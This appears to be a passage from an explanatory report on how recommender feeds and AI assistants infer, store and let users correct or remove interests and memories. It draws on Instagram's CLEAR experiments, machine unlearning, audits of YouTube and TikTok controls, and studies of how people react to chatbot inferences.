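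*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) reports a similar survey of thousands of American users of a video platform. The researchers grouped each person's recent videos by similarity, and a language model named the interest behind each group. More than 80% of respondents said the name summarised the videos "very closely" or "extremely closely", but only 71% were strongly interested in seeing more of them. Some profiles left out a main interest, relied on a few stray views, included an interest the person had lost, or were repetitive.

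Sun and colleagues found a much larger gap between describing someone's behaviour correctly and describing the person correctly. They gave MovieLens users summaries of their recent interests, the films they had long enjoyed and the films they had long disliked. In a sample of 100 sets of summaries, the researchers found that 98% matched the topics the software had extracted from people's ratings. Yet users who edited their summaries removed or completely rewrote over half of the sentences about their dislikes, but kept nearly two-thirds of those about films they enjoyed. One user wrote "Reality TV is garbage" in place of a claim that they disliked films with strong female characters, such as those played by Sarah Michelle Gellar.

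A low rating shows that a film disappointed someone, but not which feature of the film they disliked. Ratings can also reflect other people's tastes. One participant said that rating films they had watched with others had distorted the summary.

As in Meta's survey, Ruth could rate "Reality TV" as fully accurate and still remove it. Her removal would be a suppression, a standing instruction not to use an interest, so even a perfectly accurate list would need an edit button. Another user might remove the same entry because her husband watches dating shows on her phone. CLEAR doesn't need to distinguish her correction from Ruth's suppression, since both users want the feed to stop using the entry.

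### From an edit to the next video

When Ruth types "Painting", the system tidies the wording and checks it against Meta's rules on sensitive or abusive topics. If the topic passes, the system adds it to her profile immediately. The three-event rule doesn't apply because she is stating what she wants, not describing what she has watched.

The system then has to find painting videos, since her ordinary shortlist may contain none. It searches for the word "Painting" and for variations adapted to her profile, and it looks for videos whose embeddings are close to that of the word. Once she has watched a few lessons, it can also look for videos watched by people with similar viewing habits, keeping only those about painting. Without that filter, the search could return videos on other subjects that watercolour fans enjoy.

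These videos join the ordinary candidates for ranking. Under the scoring formula described earlier, they would usually rank below dating clips, so the system temporarily raises their scores. It can also reserve a few places near the top of the feed for a recently added interest, where a lesson doesn't have to outscore other videos. Facebook has a similar list and also lets people type requests to a chatbot. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook also gives added topics extra weight only for a limited period.

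Ruth would soon tire of the feed if CLEAR showed her every painting video it could find. CLEAR therefore keeps a running count of how much painting she has seen, with older views gradually counting for less. It promotes the topic less when the count is high and fetches new videos when the count falls. Guo and colleagues tested a more up-to-date version of this count for six days, and it reduced their measure of "flooding" by 15.4%. In a separate week-long experiment, better rules for deciding which topics to restock led to a relative increase of 8.34% in the share of active interests for which people watched a matching video for at least three seconds.

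When a user removes "Reality TV", the system takes the entry off the profile and filters out videos in the matching group. This filter will miss some dating clips, for instance those the system has filed under comedy, so Meta also tested lowering the rank of videos that resemble the removed interest.

When Instagram recommends a post because of an interest on the list, it adds a label such as "From Running", which the user can tap to change that preference. This gives people some of the token transparency that Bovens wanted. But a post without a label could be there for any other reason, and Ruth might have the most reason to ask about those posts.

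### Does the feed follow the edit?

Among people who watched more than ten videos after adding new interests, the average user received at least one matching video that day for 79.6% of those interests. Of eligible users with an added interest, 82.6% had feeds in which at least one in twenty recommendations matched what they had asked for. An AI model that examined the videos themselves classified 87.2% of the supposed matches as being about the topic. On a small test set, its labels had matched human labels between 93% and 98% of the time.

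Instagram would have shown some of those videos anyway. To find out how many, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned Instagram users to the full system or to one of four versions, each with one more part switched off than the version before.

| Part switched off, in order | Further fall in same-day delivery |
|---|---|
| Higher scores for added interests | 8.7 percentage points |
| Reserved places near the top | 11.1 points |
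| Filtering of unwanted topics | No measurable change |
| Special searches for added interests | 13.7 points |

Switching everything off lowered delivery by 33.5 percentage points. Since the overall rate was 79.6%, this suggests that roughly 46% of new interests would have received a matching video on the same day without any of these parts, although the experiment defined delivery slightly more narrowly. People often ask for topics that the feed already shows them. The effect on someone like Ruth, who is asking for something she has never watched, could be larger or smaller than average.

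Each part's figure depends on the order in which the parts were removed. Guo and colleagues removed the searches last, after the higher scores and reserved places. Removing them first might have caused a greater loss, because a reserved place does little good without a painting video to fill it. When they counted only the first 16 videos people saw, each of the three parts contributed 12 to 13 points. The results therefore show that all three parts matter, but not that the searches matter most.

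The evidence that removal works is weaker. Compared with the existing filter alone, lowering the rank of similar videos reduced the share of suppressed interests that reappeared the same day by 11.8%, and the reduction was 24.0% after 28 days. These are relative changes, and Guo and colleagues don't report how often suppressed interests came back with the existing filter alone. If half had been reappearing the same day, an 11.8% cut would still leave about 44% reappearing. Ruth should expect to see painting soon after asking for it, but she has less reason to expect reality TV to disappear.

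### Do people watch what they asked for?

Guo and colleagues also compared how people responded to videos matching their added interests with how they responded to the other recommendations in their feeds. A second comparison used videos people had found by searching.

| Response to videos matching an added interest | Compared with other recommendations | Compared with search results |
|---|---|---|
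| Likes | 11.55% against 9.90% | 1.9 times as many |
| Skips within three seconds | 1.6 points more | 8.4 points fewer |
| Viewing time per video | 10% less | 26% more |

Using the app's feedback controls, people also gave matching videos 6.44 positive taps for every negative one, compared with 2.95 for other recommendations.

Ruth might do the same, liking a painting lesson because she is glad to see it and then scrolling on because she is tired. If that explains the pattern, it resembles what Khambatta and colleagues found with news articles that matched people's ideals. But videos on requested topics may simply be shorter, or the system may be worse at choosing a good painting lesson than a good dating clip. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody assigned the videos to people at random.

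Whatever the cause, a company that judged requested videos by viewing time would conclude that requests made the feed worse, while one that counted likes would conclude that they made it better. CLEAR also sends people's reactions back into the ordinary recommender. Guo and colleagues intend the recommender to learn about new interests this way and eventually find suitable videos without special help. But if Ruth keeps skipping lessons on tired evenings, the recommender will also learn from those skips.

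### What people do with an editable summary

As with older controls, most people may never change their list, as Social Media Today predicted when Instagram launched the feature. Sun and colleagues' trial used a button on the home page and a pop-up message to alert MovieLens users to their summaries. Over eight weeks, 216 of 1,775 active users (12%) made edits, typically one or two each.

People who made a single edit also looked at more than three times as many films on the site as those who made none, and rated 63% more, after the researchers adjusted for everyone's activity in the previous eight weeks. Sun and colleagues conclude that criticising the summary makes people more engaged and reflective, but their design can't establish this because there was no control group and people chose whether to edit. Someone with a free month is likely to watch more films and also more likely to edit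 their profile.

Users could read and edit their profiles, but the edits had no effect on what MovieLens recommended, so better recommendations could not explain the difference either. Only 26 people completed the final survey, and they reported that the summaries did little to help them understand their own preferences. One dismissed the AI behind the summaries as "a global averaging calculator".

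In their conference paper on the study, *Productively Wrong* (2026), Sun and colleagues nevertheless argue that a summary can be useful without being accurate, because a plausible mistake makes people think about what they do like. Four participants described their tastes before and after the trial, and the later descriptions were mostly more specific. The hope that mistakes will prompt reflection is reasonable for films, on a site where an uncorrected mistake has no consequences. On Instagram, a mistaken entry can bring more videos of the wrong kind, and users who never open the list won't be prompted to correct it. A wrong guess about someone's health would also be harder to treat as an invitation to reflect.

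Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, studied what people might want beyond a list of topics. They built a mock-up of TikTok with settings that real feeds lack, and walked 19 people through it in 75-minute sessions. Participants could choose how much weight to give their searches, their friends' activity or their age and location, and whether recent behaviour should count more than older behaviour. A "Data Diary" showed how their actions had changed their recommendations.

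On a five-point scale, participants rated their usual recommenders 2.95 for transparency and 2.77 for control, and the mock-up 4.63 and 4.51. But the mock-up was a demonstration that made no recommendations, and participants gave their ratings to the researchers who had just presented it. The earlier experiments with fake sliders are another reason not to take such ratings as proof that controls work. Some participants said they would trust a platform more just because the settings existed, even if they never used them.

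Five participants found the diary informative, five felt watched, and five complained that they couldn't edit or delete anything in it. One said that information without the power to act on it gave an "illusion of control", and another thought that a record nobody can edit might increase the feeling of surveillance. If these participants are typical, showing people a profile they can't correct could leave them feeling worse about it. But the participant who spoke of an illusion also said he would rather know what a system had recorded, even if it was scary. Another noticed that having so many settings made her think more about adjusting her feed and less about whether the company was selling her data.

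### What the list leaves to the company

Meta built CLEAR, ran the experiments and chose which results to publish, and everyone who wrote the paper works there. Randomly assigning users is a strong method, but outsiders can't repeat the experiments without access to Instagram's systems.

Users also see only some of the interests the system has inferred, because the list is a ranked selection from a larger set. That larger set is incomplete too. In a separate test, only 54.4% of the events in people's histories matched any interest the system had kept. The recommender can still learn from the other events through its embeddings. Guo and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole system visible. Ruth could therefore correct every entry on her list, and the feed could still respond to a pattern that has no entry.

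The list also covers only topics. Ruth can ask for less reality TV, but the list has no entry for her habit of watching more when she is lonely, so she can't tell the system not to act on that. She also can't use a topic to say that she would welcome a gradual change in her tastes but object to a sudden one. The list gives her a say mainly over one of the four aspects of influence that people may care about, what the system infers, and only over inferences that can be expressed as video topics.

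Meta decides which requests count. If someone types an interest that fails its checks, the app shows an error message. Other choices are missing. When Your Algorithm reached Instagram's main feed, Bell (2026) pointed out in *You Can Personalize Your Instagram Algorithm Now* that people couldn't use it to see more posts from accounts they follow. This modest request requires no inference by the system, but it could conflict with the company's interests, since Social Media Today credits recommended videos with growth in the app's use.

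Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* describes a partial alternative, a "Latest" feed on tablets that shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order, without recommendations. Ruth could use it to keep up with her sister, but she would find painting lessons there only if she already followed someone who posts them.

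## Undoing a profile and making the correction last

Ruth has taken "Reality TV" off her list, but Meta still has a record of two years of dating shows, and the recommender still has the numbers it learned from them. "Undoing" an inference can mean hiding it, stopping its use, deleting the data behind it, or removing that data's effect on a trained model. A "Remove" button could do any of these, and which one it does affects how the dating shows can come back.

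### Four ways to undo an inference

Hiding an inference changes only what the user sees. Instagram's list shows only some of the interests it has inferred, so an entry can disappear from the list while the feed keeps using it.

Suppression leaves the evidence in place and adds an instruction not to act on it. Guo and colleagues say that in CLEAR the instruction stays in force until the user changes it. The company therefore has to keep a record of what the user rejected. That suits Ruth, but not someone who wants the company to forget that he looked up a disease. Suppression also depends on how well the software recognises related videos, and in Meta's own tests some suppressed interests reappeared.

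Deleting history doesn't tell the system to stop inferring an interest from future viewing. An inferred interest in CLEAR can expire when too little of the user's history supports it, so Ruth might get rid of "Reality TV" by deleting the clips. But if she watched three dating shows next month, the system could infer the interest again, with no record that she had ever objected. It may not even need new evidence from her to recommend a dating show. If, say, 70% of people who finish the cookery videos Ruth likes also finish dating shows, her cookery videos would still give the system a reason to offer her one.

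Deleting records also does not change a model that has already learned from them. Machine unlearning methods are meant to change the model so that it no longer reflects those records.

| | What changes | What survives | How the interest can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | The list on the screen | The inference, the data and the model | It never stopped affecting the feed |
| Suppression | Whether the system may use the inference | The data, the model and a record of the instruction | The filter misses related videos, or later behaviour overrides the instruction |
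| Deletion | The stored history | The trained model, the user's other data and everyone else's | The user watches similar videos again, or resembles people who do |
| Unlearning | The trained model | The user's other data and everyone else's | The model learns from new viewing, or infers the interest from the remaining data |

### What it takes for a model to forget

*Explain, Then Forget* (2026) defines successful unlearning by comparison with a "gold model", which is trained from scratch on the full set of training records, D, except the records to forget, F. This is the model the company would have had if Ruth had never watched those clips. Retraining a large recommender for every request would cost far too much, so researchers look for faster ways to get nearly the same recommendations. They want to remove the influence of F completely while keeping the recommendations about as good as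 the gold model's.

These aims conflict. *Learning to Fast Unrank in Collaborative Filtering Recommendation* (2025) distinguishes exact unlearning, which guarantees complete removal, from approximate unlearning, which is faster but may leave some influence behind. One exact method splits the training data into parts, trains a model on each and combines the results. To forget Ruth's clips, the company retrains only the models that used them. But if twenty people ask on the same day and their records are in twenty different parts, it has to retrain twenty models. Some approximate methods instead estimate how much the deleted records changed the model's numbers and reverse that change. *Obliviate* (2026) adds that methods that thoroughly remove the deleted data's influence often make recommendations worse for the remaining data.

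It is also hard to check that a model has forgotten something. *Obliviate* points out that a model trained on everything and one retrained without the deleted records can have quite different numbers, even from the same starting point. Different numbers can also produce identical recommendations, as Ruth's two possible embeddings did earlier. An auditor would therefore learn more from comparing the models' recommendations than their numbers.

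Even perfect unlearning might disappoint Ruth. The gold model would have no record of her dating clips, but it would have data on her cookery videos and on similar viewers, 70% of whom like dating shows, so it could still recommend those shows to her. Unlearning gives her the feed she would have had without certain records, but she wanted one that doesn't act on a certain conclusion, however the system reached it.

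*LEGO* (2025) describes a variant that comes closer to this, called "attribute unlearning". It targets a characteristic the model has learned about users, whereas ordinary unlearning targets particular training records. This would better suit an inference such as loneliness, which may come from hundreds of small habits rather than one video that could be deleted. But attribute unlearning changes only what the model contains now. If the company kept training the model on data from Ruth's evenings, the model might infer her loneliness again, so she would also need a continuing instruction.

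### Starting again with a reset

Most people can't ask a platform to unlearn anything, but many can reset their recommendations. Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024) announced an option that clears recommended content from Explore, Reels and the main feed. Recommendations then gradually become personal again, based on the posts and accounts the user interacts with. During the reset, users can review the accounts they follow, but they don't have to unfollow any. Webwise's *Reset your algorithm*, an Irish guide for parents, notes that the reset doesn't change the ads people see.

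Other platforms offer similar resets but differ in what they keep. Snapchat resets most of the signals it uses but may still tailor videos to a person's demographic group. On YouTube, people start afresh by deleting their watch and search history. TikTok's "refresh" shows people a feed as if they had just signed up, according to Grover and Wang, who work for the company. But Salvatore, an expert quoted in Mozilla's guide to the feature, says that it doesn't delete any data from TikTok's servers and that old interests come back after a while. Both accounts could be true, since a company can temporarily stop using data without deleting it.

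A reset suits someone who objects to most of what the feed has learned. He may have shared his phone with a teenager for a year, or come out of a bad period that shaped everything he watched. He wants the feed to relearn his preferences, and he would struggle to list every wrong inference.

Ruth has a narrower complaint. If she reset her feed, she would lose the cookery videos she likes along with the dating shows. She might then watch a dating show on her first tired evening, and the feed might start recommending them again, because the reset would have erased the evidence of her interest without recording that she rejected it. She needs a targeted correction, which leaves the rest of her profile unchanged and stays in force even if she watches another dating show.

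### Two weeks of reading about an illness

*You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, by news recommender researcher Christoph Trattner (2026), describes how one episode can distort an otherwise useful feed. While a friend waits for test results, you spend two weeks anxiously looking up the illness the doctors suspect and following news of possible treatments. The results are good and you stop thinking about it, but your feed may keep recommending the subject because it recorded what you paid attention to but not why.

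The problem may not fix itself as the evidence gets older. Suppose it happened to Ruth, whose feed uses a simple rule. Each article she opens adds 1 to her score for the illness, the score halves every two weeks, and the system drops the interest when the score falls below 2. Her score is 40 when the results arrive. If she opens nothing more, the interest disappears in the ninth week. But the feed keeps showing her alarming headlines because it has recorded the interest, and if she opens just one a week, her score never falls below 2.4 and the interest lasts indefinitely.

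Ruth could delete the two weeks of reading, if she can find all of it. That would suit her if her only complaint is that those weeks were unusual. If she doesn't want to see anything about the illness for a while, she needs to give an instruction, and Trattner argues that its scope and duration should be clear. Reducing a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different requests. Ruth should expect an occasional article if she reduces the topic, but none for the month if she pauses it. Reading one related article shouldn't end the pause without her knowledge. TikTok acknowledges that its topic controls don't remove subjects entirely, so they can only reduce them.

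When setting the scope of a correction, the system also needs to distinguish a subject from a source and a style of coverage. In Trattner's example, a reader wants fewer disaster videos but still wants her local newspaper. Pausing recommendations about a disaster shouldn't unfollow the paper or stop her finding its reports through search. Because topics overlap, the system should show her its interpretation of her request and let her correct it.

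Trattner makes three requirements central:

- An explicit pause or removal stays in force for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it.
- Users can suspend one inferred interest and keep the preferences they find useful.
- The platform explains how it will choose recommendations afterwards, for example whether popular posts or followed sources will fill the gap.

He would let softer "show less" requests adapt to behaviour, as long as users know that they do.

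The requirement that a correction last rules out a common design, which adds the user's request to other ranking signals in a weighted sum. Meta combines people's written requests on Facebook with its existing signals. If it adds them up as CTRL-Rec does, high predicted engagement can outweigh the request. A company that promises to exclude a topic has to filter it out before ranking, as CLEAR tries to do. Filters also make mistakes, but engineers can treat a dating show that gets through a filter as a fault, whereas a weighted sum may let it through by design.

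### When an old instruction no longer fits

A permanent exclusion can also stop reflecting what someone wants. Ruth might exclude the illness this year and develop it herself in five years, when she would want to hear about new treatments. By then she may have forgotten the instruction, and nothing in her feed would remind her, because she can't notice a missing article the way she would notice an unwanted video. She might also exclude dating shows in January and want to watch them with her sister by December.

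Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the methods chapter of a report that criticises YouTube's controls, concedes that it may be wrong for one click to suppress a whole topic for ever, and that what people watch afterwards might justify recommending similar videos again. A YouTube spokesperson gave Gizmodo a different defence, saying that its controls don't filter out entire topics or viewpoints because doing so could create echo chambers. That is a reason for overriding a viewer's instruction for her own good, even if she still means it. The echo-chamber argument has some force for political videos, but very little for someone who wants a month without videos about a disease.

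A change of mind can look the same as a lapse. If Ruth watches a dating show six months after excluding such shows, she may have come to enjoy them without regret, or she may have had a bad evening. Her viewing is a good reason to ask whether her preference has changed, but not enough to assume that it has. However, a system that asked every time she hesitated over a dating clip would be tempting her to give in, and a company that gained from her viewing would have a motive to keep asking.

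Fixed end dates reduce both problems. The system could offer a month's pause by default for a topic someone has just read about intensively, and ask once at the end whether to renew it. For exclusions without an end date, it could list the user's standing instructions once a year. Someone with good reasons never to see a topic again, such as a person who has stopped gambling, should be able to refuse even these reminders.

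### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

The best-known audit of these controls, *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), is now several years old. The researchers studied YouTube for the non-profit Mozilla Foundation with 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. The software randomly assigned the volunteers to groups. For some groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of four messages: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history". For others it sent nothing, so the researchers could see how many similar videos YouTube would have recommended anyway.

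From December 2021 to June 2022, 6,147 volunteers rejected 30,314 videos. Research assistants judged about 44,000 pairs of a rejected video and a later recommendation to see whether the two were too similar. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of the unwanted recommendations and "Not interested" only 11%, according to Engadget.

These percentages are reductions relative to the group whose button did nothing. In that group, a model trained on the assistants' judgements classified about 2.3% of all recommendations as too similar to a rejected video. If the same reductions applied across all recommendations, "Not interested" would have lowered that share to about 2.0% and "Don't recommend channel" to 1.3%.

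Mozilla's results chapter, *Meager and inadequate*, also looked at how long the effects lasted. The buttons' effectiveness did not change significantly between the first week, the first month and later. Similar videos became rarer with time, but this also happened to people whose button did nothing. Somebody who pressed a button and saw the topic fade over two months might therefore credit the button with a decline that would have happened anyway.

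### Later audits of YouTube and TikTok

In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) tested the same controls with automated accounts and got very different results. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four political or anti-religious topics, then used one control up to 40 times. The researchers compared the topic's share of the homepage before and after.

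| YouTube control | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Ricks and McCrosky) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for watched videos, 30% for recommended ones |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |

"Not interested" came last in one study and first in the other. Repetition may explain much of this difference. Mozilla's volunteers who rejected any videos rejected about five each on average, while the automated accounts pressed the button whenever their topic appeared across 40 visits to the homepage. The volunteers could also watch similar videos afterwards, which the automated accounts never did. Liu and colleagues' percentages are imprecise because they collected only ten homepage recommendations from each account at each stage, with five accounts for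 each combination of topic and control.

In these studies, the controls worked less well on recommendations shown beside a video that was already playing. Mozilla found weaker effects there than on the homepage, and Liu and colleagues found no significant effect. Even after accounts had repeatedly used "Don't recommend channel" on right-wing politics, 24% of their homepage recommendations came from other channels on that topic. In a survey, 44% of American YouTube users didn't know that "Not interested" existed.

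Liu and colleagues measured the result as soon as the clicking stopped, so their study can't show whether it lasted. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied what happened after that point on TikTok. They found a way to copy an account's viewing history to new accounts, so that accounts with the same past could behave differently from then on.

Their accounts searched for videos on cooking, fitness or sports betting, watched 25 of them, and then watched every video on that topic among 200 in the main feed. The topic soon made up 38% to 45% of the feed. In an initial test with cooking, cooking videos then made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not interested".

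In the main experiment, copied accounts rejected a topic for 200 videos. Some then resumed watching it while their twins kept rejecting it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" when the account that resumed watching received significantly more of the topic than its twin.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
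| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

"Not interested" gave more protection than skipping, but in a third of the runs the topic came back once the account watched videos about it again. That could be serious for someone trying to stop gambling, but it may be just what someone wants if she has changed her mind about cooking. The button has no stated duration, so these results can't show that TikTok broke a promise.

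Audits also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier experiments after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly. Small differences in how the automated accounts behaved could also change the results. These figures may therefore not describe how YouTube or TikTok works today.

### How to test whether a correction lasts

Suppose a platform lets Ruth exclude dating shows for 90 days. To test the exclusion, a researcher could set up two identical accounts with histories like hers and record how many dating shows the platform recommends to each. The researcher then turns on the exclusion for only one account and uses both in the same way, occasionally searching for a dating show and watching it. A third account, never used to watch dating shows, shows how often the platform recommends them to people with no known interest. The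 researcher counts the dating shows in all three feeds repeatedly until the 90 days are over.

These invented results show why each account is necessary:

| Share of dating shows in the feed | Before | Day 1 | Day 30 | Day 89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account with the exclusion | 30% | 2% | 6% | 14% |
| Matched account without it | 30% | 29% | 22% | 15% |
| Account that never watched them | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

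By day 89, the exclusion was having almost no effect. The share of dating shows had fallen by more than half, but the matched account's share had fallen almost as far, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the exclusion's effect.

The standard for success depends on what the user asked for. "Show less" should keep the topic clearly below its level in the matched account. Deleting or unlearning the history should bring the topic down towards its level in the account that never watched dating shows, unless the user's other viewing predicts an interest in them. An exclusion should keep the topic close to zero, even if it is popular with everyone. In the TikTok test, "Not interested" brought cooking down to about its level in accounts with no history, which would be a good result for a request to forget an interest but a failure for an exclusion.

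The researcher would need many sets of accounts, because identical histories don't produce identical feeds. Each measurement also has to include enough videos. If none of 200 videos are dating shows, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The researcher should also check that Ruth's cookery videos still appear, since a filter could pass the test by removing far too much. For a pause, the measurements should continue past day 90, because a topic that can't return after the end date has been excluded without her agreement.

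## What AI assistants remember and infer about their users

Ruth also uses an AI assistant, which has better evidence about her than her feed does. The feed records that she stopped scrolling for twelve seconds, while she has told the assistant that she wants to paint more, doesn't own a car and has argued with her sister. People tell assistants such things to get help with a particular task, and may not expect them to come up again. The assistant can also use them to decide what to say to her and how to say it, so her preferences about influence apply to whole conversations as well as to lists of videos.

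### How an assistant personalizes its answers

Software collects text about Ruth and adds it to the context of the assistant's language model, which is everything the model reads before it writes a reply. Talking to her doesn't normally change the model itself. Some of this text is saved facts. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives examples such as "Remember that I don't own a car." The software can also search her past chats for passages relevant to her new question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Or a language model can summarise her chats, and the software adds the summary to later conversations. An older version of Claude's memory rewrote its summary every 24 hours, while the current one saves separate topics during the chat.

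Suppose Ruth asks an AI assistant for something to do on Saturday. The software finds a note that she has no car and an old chat about watercolours, and adds both to the model's context along with her question. The model suggests a painting class near a bus stop. Without the added text, it might have suggested a drive to the coast.

The added text can also come from outside the chats. Gemini can draw on a user's email, photos, searches and YouTube history if she connects those services. Its voice mode can now also use past chats and some connected apps, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026).

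Ruth could read these memories because they are plain text, unlike her feed's embeddings, which she can't usefully read. But even if she read all the stored notes, she wouldn't know what a model will infer from them.

### What she said and what the system concluded

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memories from inferences. A memory is something the system extracts from what a user said, even if it changes the wording, while an inference is a conclusion the user never stated.

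The main example is a request for help with an email asking a manager for sick leave. Suppose Ruth makes this request and mentions that she woke up with a fever again but can still send a client some files tonight. The system could store all of that as memories. A model could also combine her words with general knowledge about workplaces to infer what kind of job she has, that she may have a continuing health problem, and that she feels she can't let her manager down even when she is ill.

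Ruth can judge a memory by asking whether she wants the system to keep it. With an inference, she also needs to ask whether it is true and whether one email was enough evidence for it. Deleting the inference may not help much, because a model that can still read the email can draw the same conclusion again. It can also do this while writing a reply, without the software saving an entry she could find. She could try to leave revealing details out of her messages, but Monteiro and colleagues cite research showing that people struggle to predict what a model can infer from their writing.

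### What users can see, correct and switch off

The companies' help pages describe fairly extensive controls over memory. The table summarises OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and several Google pages, including the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Some controls depend on the user's plan and country.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
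|---|---|---|---|
| What users can view | A summary, any saved memories, and sources under some replies | A list of topics, and links to past chats that a reply refers to | A memory summary, saved information, and sources for some replies |
| How they can correct it | Type a correction or edit a saved memory | Edit a topic, or ask for the change in a chat | Change the summary or the saved information |
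| How they can switch it off | Turn memory off, or start an "Unpersonalized" temporary chat | Pause memory, erase it all, or turn it off for one chat | Disconnect apps, or turn personalization off for one chat |
| What can remain after they delete a chat | Separate saved memories | Memories made from that chat | Information in connected apps, and chats that human reviewers have read |

Removing a fact from an assistant's memory can take several steps. If Ruth wants ChatGPT to forget her fever, she may have to delete the saved memory, the chat where she mentioned it, the line in the summary and any file or connected email that refers to it. Google tells Gemini users to delete the relevant chats and also disconnect the app that holds the information, because Gemini could otherwise find it again in the remaining source. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years,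 even if the user deletes it, although Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers.

ChatGPT also has a button labelled "Don't mention this again". OpenAI says this reduces future references to the information, which is less than the suppression Ruth wanted from her feed. If she used the button for her illness, the assistant might stop mentioning the fever but still suggest gentler activities because of it. Some people would be happy with that, while others would want the illness to have no effect.

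By default, Claude doesn't store information about health, religion, politics, gender identity and similar matters. Users can opt in, and then see a notice each time it saves such information. It never saves some details, such as immigration status or criminal history, even on request. These rules govern storage, so they wouldn't stop a model from inferring an illness while helping with an email.

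All three companies leave some things out of the user's view or control. OpenAI acknowledges that its summary omits details and that the sources under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. Google promises only that Gemini "will try" to reference or explain what it used from connected services, and warns elsewhere that its label for saved information sometimes appears by mistake. Anthropic says its list shows everything Claude remembers, but a list of memories doesn't show the conclusions a model draws from them. Turning memory off doesn't end every use of a person's chats. OpenAI may still use some context in rare, high-risk situations, and Google keeps even temporary chats for 72 hours, partly for safety.

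### How people react to inferences about themselves

To learn how people would feel if they could see such inferences, Monteiro and colleagues built the Reflective Layer, a tool that analyses a person's exported ChatGPT history. A language model first extracts factual observations from the user's messages, such as "User woke up with a fever again." It then combines related observations into inferences, gives each one a confidence score, and sorts them into six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. It also estimates how sensitive each inference is from the type of information, the setting it came from, what people would normally expect and what harm disclosure could do. Users can trace any inference back to the messages behind it.

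Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States tried the tool in 90-minute sessions. They spent about 15 minutes exploring the inferences about themselves and picked one from each category. The tool then added the most sensitive remaining inference in each category, so each person had twelve to judge, except one who had eleven. Participants rated their inferences, 215 in total, on five-point scales, then described and sketched the limits they would want.

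Participants were more curious than upset, rating their interest at 4.33 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.72 for feeling afraid and 1.67 for feeling upset. They considered 77% of the inferences accurate, and their average comfort rating was 3.97. One participant compared the tool to a journal that revealed patterns he hadn't noticed in his chats.

Even so, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Some inferences misrepresented them. When one participant pasted in a job advertisement, the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about them. Another asked for something once, and the tool described it as a habit. Participants rated 22 inferences low on both accuracy and comfort.

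Other inferences were accurate but clashed with how people expected the system to use what they had told it. Someone who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no reason for it to know about family or emotional matters. Another participant was uneasy, given the political climate, about an inference connecting legal records with gender identity. Of the 166 accurate inferences, 15 made participants uncomfortable, and participants judged 23 not worth the system knowing.

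Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when they were also surprised by them. The 23 inferences that they found both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but expected. One woman, whose chats had led the tool to infer that she might be socially isolated, said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the inference, but she hadn't realised that the tool could draw it from her messages.

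Comfort also depended on who would use the inference.

| Proposed use | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform improves future conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers choose advertisements | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Third-party tools take actions for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

Participants saw the platform as a company they had chosen to deal with, and the others as outsiders. Several worried that advertisers would exploit weaknesses such as a health condition. Monteiro and colleagues note that OpenAI has introduced advertisements based on what people discuss with ChatGPT. Google says it doesn't currently use Gemini chats to show ads and will tell users if that changes.

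Each question paired one recipient with one purpose, so readers can't tell from the ratings whether the recipient or the purpose bothered people. They might have objected just as much if the platform itself had used the inferences for advertising. About half of the participants also found third-party tools too abstract to distinguish from advertisers. One participant objected to silent adaptation, whoever carried it out. He said "I think that's when it gets creepy" of an assistant changing how it talks to someone, and he found advertisements less intrusive than a system that quietly adapted to him.

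The participants were young and used to AI, and people who dread being profiled may be less likely to volunteer their chat history for analysis. The inferences came from the researchers' tool, so they don't show what ChatGPT itself concludes or keeps. Curiosity about a list of inferences in a supervised session also doesn't reliably predict how someone would feel if an assistant used one of them to persuade her.

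### Forming, keeping and sharing an inference

Monteiro and colleagues conclude that people have separate preferences about three stages: generating an inference, retaining it and transmitting it to somebody else. In the example of the sick-leave email, Ruth may be glad that the assistant works out how nervous she is about her manager, because it can then suggest firmer wording. But she may not want that conclusion to affect a conversation next month about holidays. She may be happy for the assistant to keep it for future work emails, but refuse to let it reach an advertiser or a recruitment app.

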